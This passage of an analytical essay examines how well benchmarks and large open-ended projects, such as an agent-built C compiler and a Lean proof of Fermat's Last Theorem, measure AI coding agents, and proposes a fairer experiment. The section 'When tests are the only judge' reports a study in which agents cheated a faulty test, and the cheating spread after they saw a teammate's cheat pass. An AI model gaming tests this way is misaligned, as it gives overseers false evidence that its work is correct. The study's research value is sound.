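If we add checks that catch nine in ten mistakes, and the agent fixes every mistake they catch, the chance of an uncorrected mistake at each step falls from 1% to 0.1%. The project then succeeds 90% of the time, even though the agent is no better at writing code.

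With 1,000 steps and the same checks, the chance falls back to 37%. The checks would have to catch 99 mistakes in 100 to restore it to 90%. Longer projects therefore need better checks, which fits Carlini's warning that agents will solve the wrong problem unless the verifier is nearly perfect.

The steps in a real project aren't independent. A bad early design decision can spoil hundreds of later steps, while a mistake in a feature nobody uses may not matter. But the calculation shows how an agent that fails many short tasks could still finish a long project, if it can find and correct most of its mistakes there.

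Benchmarks and projects also differ in whether the agent can use the verifier while it works. A SWE-bench agent can run the project's existing tests, but the hidden tests are run only once, after it has finished. Carlini's agents could run the compiler's test suites thousands of times and use GCC to track down faults. MirrorCode is in between, since it hides about a third of the tests but lets the agent run the original program at any time. Some of the gap between the two kinds of evidence therefore comes from these rules, because an agent does better when it can keep correcting its work before the final grade.

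The agents that built the browser had much weaker checks. Their code could compile and produce a convincing screenshot but still handle tasks in the wrong order. The browser was less successful than the compiler, which fits this explanation. But the browser was about ten times as large and was built with a different company's model, so the comparison is only weak evidence.

Automatic checking also helps during training. Companies train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This is easiest when a computer can recognize a correct answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up on three measures, with the speedup concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that progress on harder-to-check work may not have sped up in the same way. In METR's November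 tests, models did worse than people at one such job, scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America.

### Fermat's Last Theorem: a complete check

Mathematical proof is the extreme case because a computer can check every step. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in 1995, in 129 pages. In September 2026, a researcher and dozens of agents finished the first complete proof in Lean, a programming language for proofs, after 11 days. Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow from what came before.

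Martin describes a second attempt, by 1,000 agents running an early version of Fable 5.2. One agent led and 999 helped, with no researcher directing them. They finished in 28.7 hours and used about a third as many output tokens as the first team.

With Lean, an agent can safely build on another agent's result without rereading the proof. No test suite gives this assurance. Anthropic's compiler passed 99% of the tests in most suites and still got 14 of 101 random programs wrong.

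However, the researchers gave the agents the theorem and 59 intermediate statements to prove, the definitions these used, a one-sentence sketch of the classical proof, and 47 smaller results that the first team had already proved. A large part of the planning was therefore already done. Lean also can't check whether a definition matches what the mathematicians intended.

Early attempts at the first proof failed even with complete checking, because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to a platform that showed which pieces still needed proof and which were ready to work on.

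Lean checks whether a proof is correct, but not whether it is well written. The first proof had 13 million lines and the second was a seventh as long, but both were correct. Cursor's old and new swarms similarly passed identical database tests with programs of very different lengths. The extra length matters in a program that people will maintain for years, though it may not matter much in a proof that nobody needs to change.

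### When tests are the only judge

Agents can also exploit an incomplete verifier, and cheating can spread through a team. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that correct code couldn't pass. In one experiment with an OpenAI model, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat pass the tests, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, but the behavior is a serious risk for large projects in which hundreds of agents share code and tests are the only check on it.

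### A few dollars or a few thousand

In some of Scale AI's early runs, GPT-5 could spend $2 on each SWE-bench Pro task. The compiler cost about 10,000 times as much, but it was also more than 900 times as long as the average reference solution in Pro. Per line of code, the agents had about 20 cents for the compiler and 2 cents for SWE-bench Pro.

MirrorCode's best-known run cost no more than SWE-bench Pro by this measure. Rebuilding gotree cost $251, or about 1.6 cents per line of the original. These comparisons are crude, because an agent may have to read thousands of lines before it can change ten. Still, they suggest that heavy spending alone doesn't explain the projects' success.

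Too small a budget can make an agent fail, and a limit of a few dollars would have stopped the gotree run almost immediately. But a larger budget doesn't guarantee success, as Claude Sonnet 5's costly run on Terminal-Bench 4.0 showed.

Money can also buy more attempts. If an agent had an independent 50% chance at every task, five attempts would solve about 97% of tasks at least once. GPT-5's record implies a lower figure. If it always solves a third of the tasks, never solves another third and has an even chance on the rest, five attempts would solve only about 66% at least once. A person or program also has to identify which attempt worked, so extra attempts help most when the verifier is good.

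Large budgets are becoming more common. Udinmwen reports that some AI researchers spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents, more than it cost to build the whole compiler. A benchmark that allows a few dollars per task may still be a fair test of routine bug fixes, but it can't show what agents accomplish on budgets that large.

### How benchmarks can mislead

Broken tests and tight limits make agents look less capable than they are, while weak tests, memorized answers and the neglect of code maintenance make them look more capable. The balance probably shifts as a benchmark ages. A new benchmark tends to have hard tasks, undiscovered faults and few published solutions, so its early scores are more likely to understate what agents can do. Over time, maintainers repair the faults and developers improve their harnesses, but the solutions may also end up in the training data, so scores a year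 later can overstate what agents can do.

Even an accurate score can mislead someone who applies it to vaguer work than the benchmark tested.

### How projects can mislead

The builder of an open-ended project usually chooses both the task and whether to publish the result. If a company tries ten projects and each has a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 89%, and outsiders may hear only about that one. Lin's January post described the browser, a code migration and a video renderer in some detail, and mentioned several other projects still running. That was more open than showing only the browser, but readers still couldn't work out a success rate.

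Carlini's project is less open to this objection, because he also reported that earlier models fell short. But he chose the task, and a C compiler suits agents unusually well, since it is easy to check and probably familiar from training. Success on such tasks may not carry over to a company's new product.

According to Cotra's figures, Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 long tasks in METR's earlier set at least some of the time, but only four reliably. Someone choosing a demonstration could use any of the 14, but a customer who pays for one attempt would care much more about the four that the model solves reliably.

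Projects usually lack a human baseline as well. No team of programmers wrote a C compiler under the same rules as Carlini's agents, so nobody knows how much longer people would have taken or how many bugs they would have left.

Open-ended projects can also make agents look worse than they are. A single run may be unlucky or have a poor harness, and Cursor's later swarm worked far better than its first. Critics may examine a famous project much more closely than anyone examines a benchmark patch. Regehr, for example, tried thousands of random inputs on the compiler, which nobody did for each SWE-bench solution.

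The results also go out of date quickly. Carlini chose something that models could "just barely achieve", so a better model should soon surpass the result. At METR's current doubling time, time horizons grow about sevenfold in ten months, roughly the time between the compiler's publication and December 2026. The faults of the February version are therefore weak evidence about what agents can't do now, although this growth doesn't mean that a new compiler would be seven times better.

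### What a fairer experiment would need

A fairer experiment would change one thing at a time. MirrorCode is a good place to start because researchers can provide or withhold the original program. They could choose 20 programs whose code has never been public and that would take between an hour and several months to write. Some agents would get the running program and its manual, and others only the manual. Within each group, half the attempts would have a budget of $10 and half a budget of $1,000.

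Five attempts under each of the four conditions would make 400 runs and cost at most $202,000 in tokens. The model, harness and hidden tests would stay the same. The tests would have to cover only behavior that the manual describes, or the agents without the original would fail unfairly. The results would show how much a better verifier helps at each length, and whether a larger budget still helps without one.

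The researchers should announce the programs before the first run and publish every attempt, including failures. To learn about ordinary work, they would also need a second set of projects, drawn at random from jobs that companies were about to give their own programmers. People could answer the agent's questions or help it when it got stuck, as long as somebody recorded the time they spent.

Human baselines would be expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people do each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars. At that rate, having two people each spend 1,000 hours on one program would cost more than $600,000. It would make sense to time people on a sample of the shorter programs and accept rougher estimates for the longest.

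The experiment should also continue after the tests pass. Researchers could give developers the finished programs, without saying whether people or agents wrote them, and ask them to add the same new feature to each. The researchers would record how long each change took and how often it broke something. This would directly measure how easy the programs are to maintain, which pass rates and demonstrations don't.

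Researchers can now afford to repeat a large project. The Hong Kong group spent $44 on tokens for its C compiler, so a hundred attempts at that price would cost $4,400, less than a quarter of what Anthropic spent on one. Paying experts to examine a hundred compilers would cost far more than writing them.
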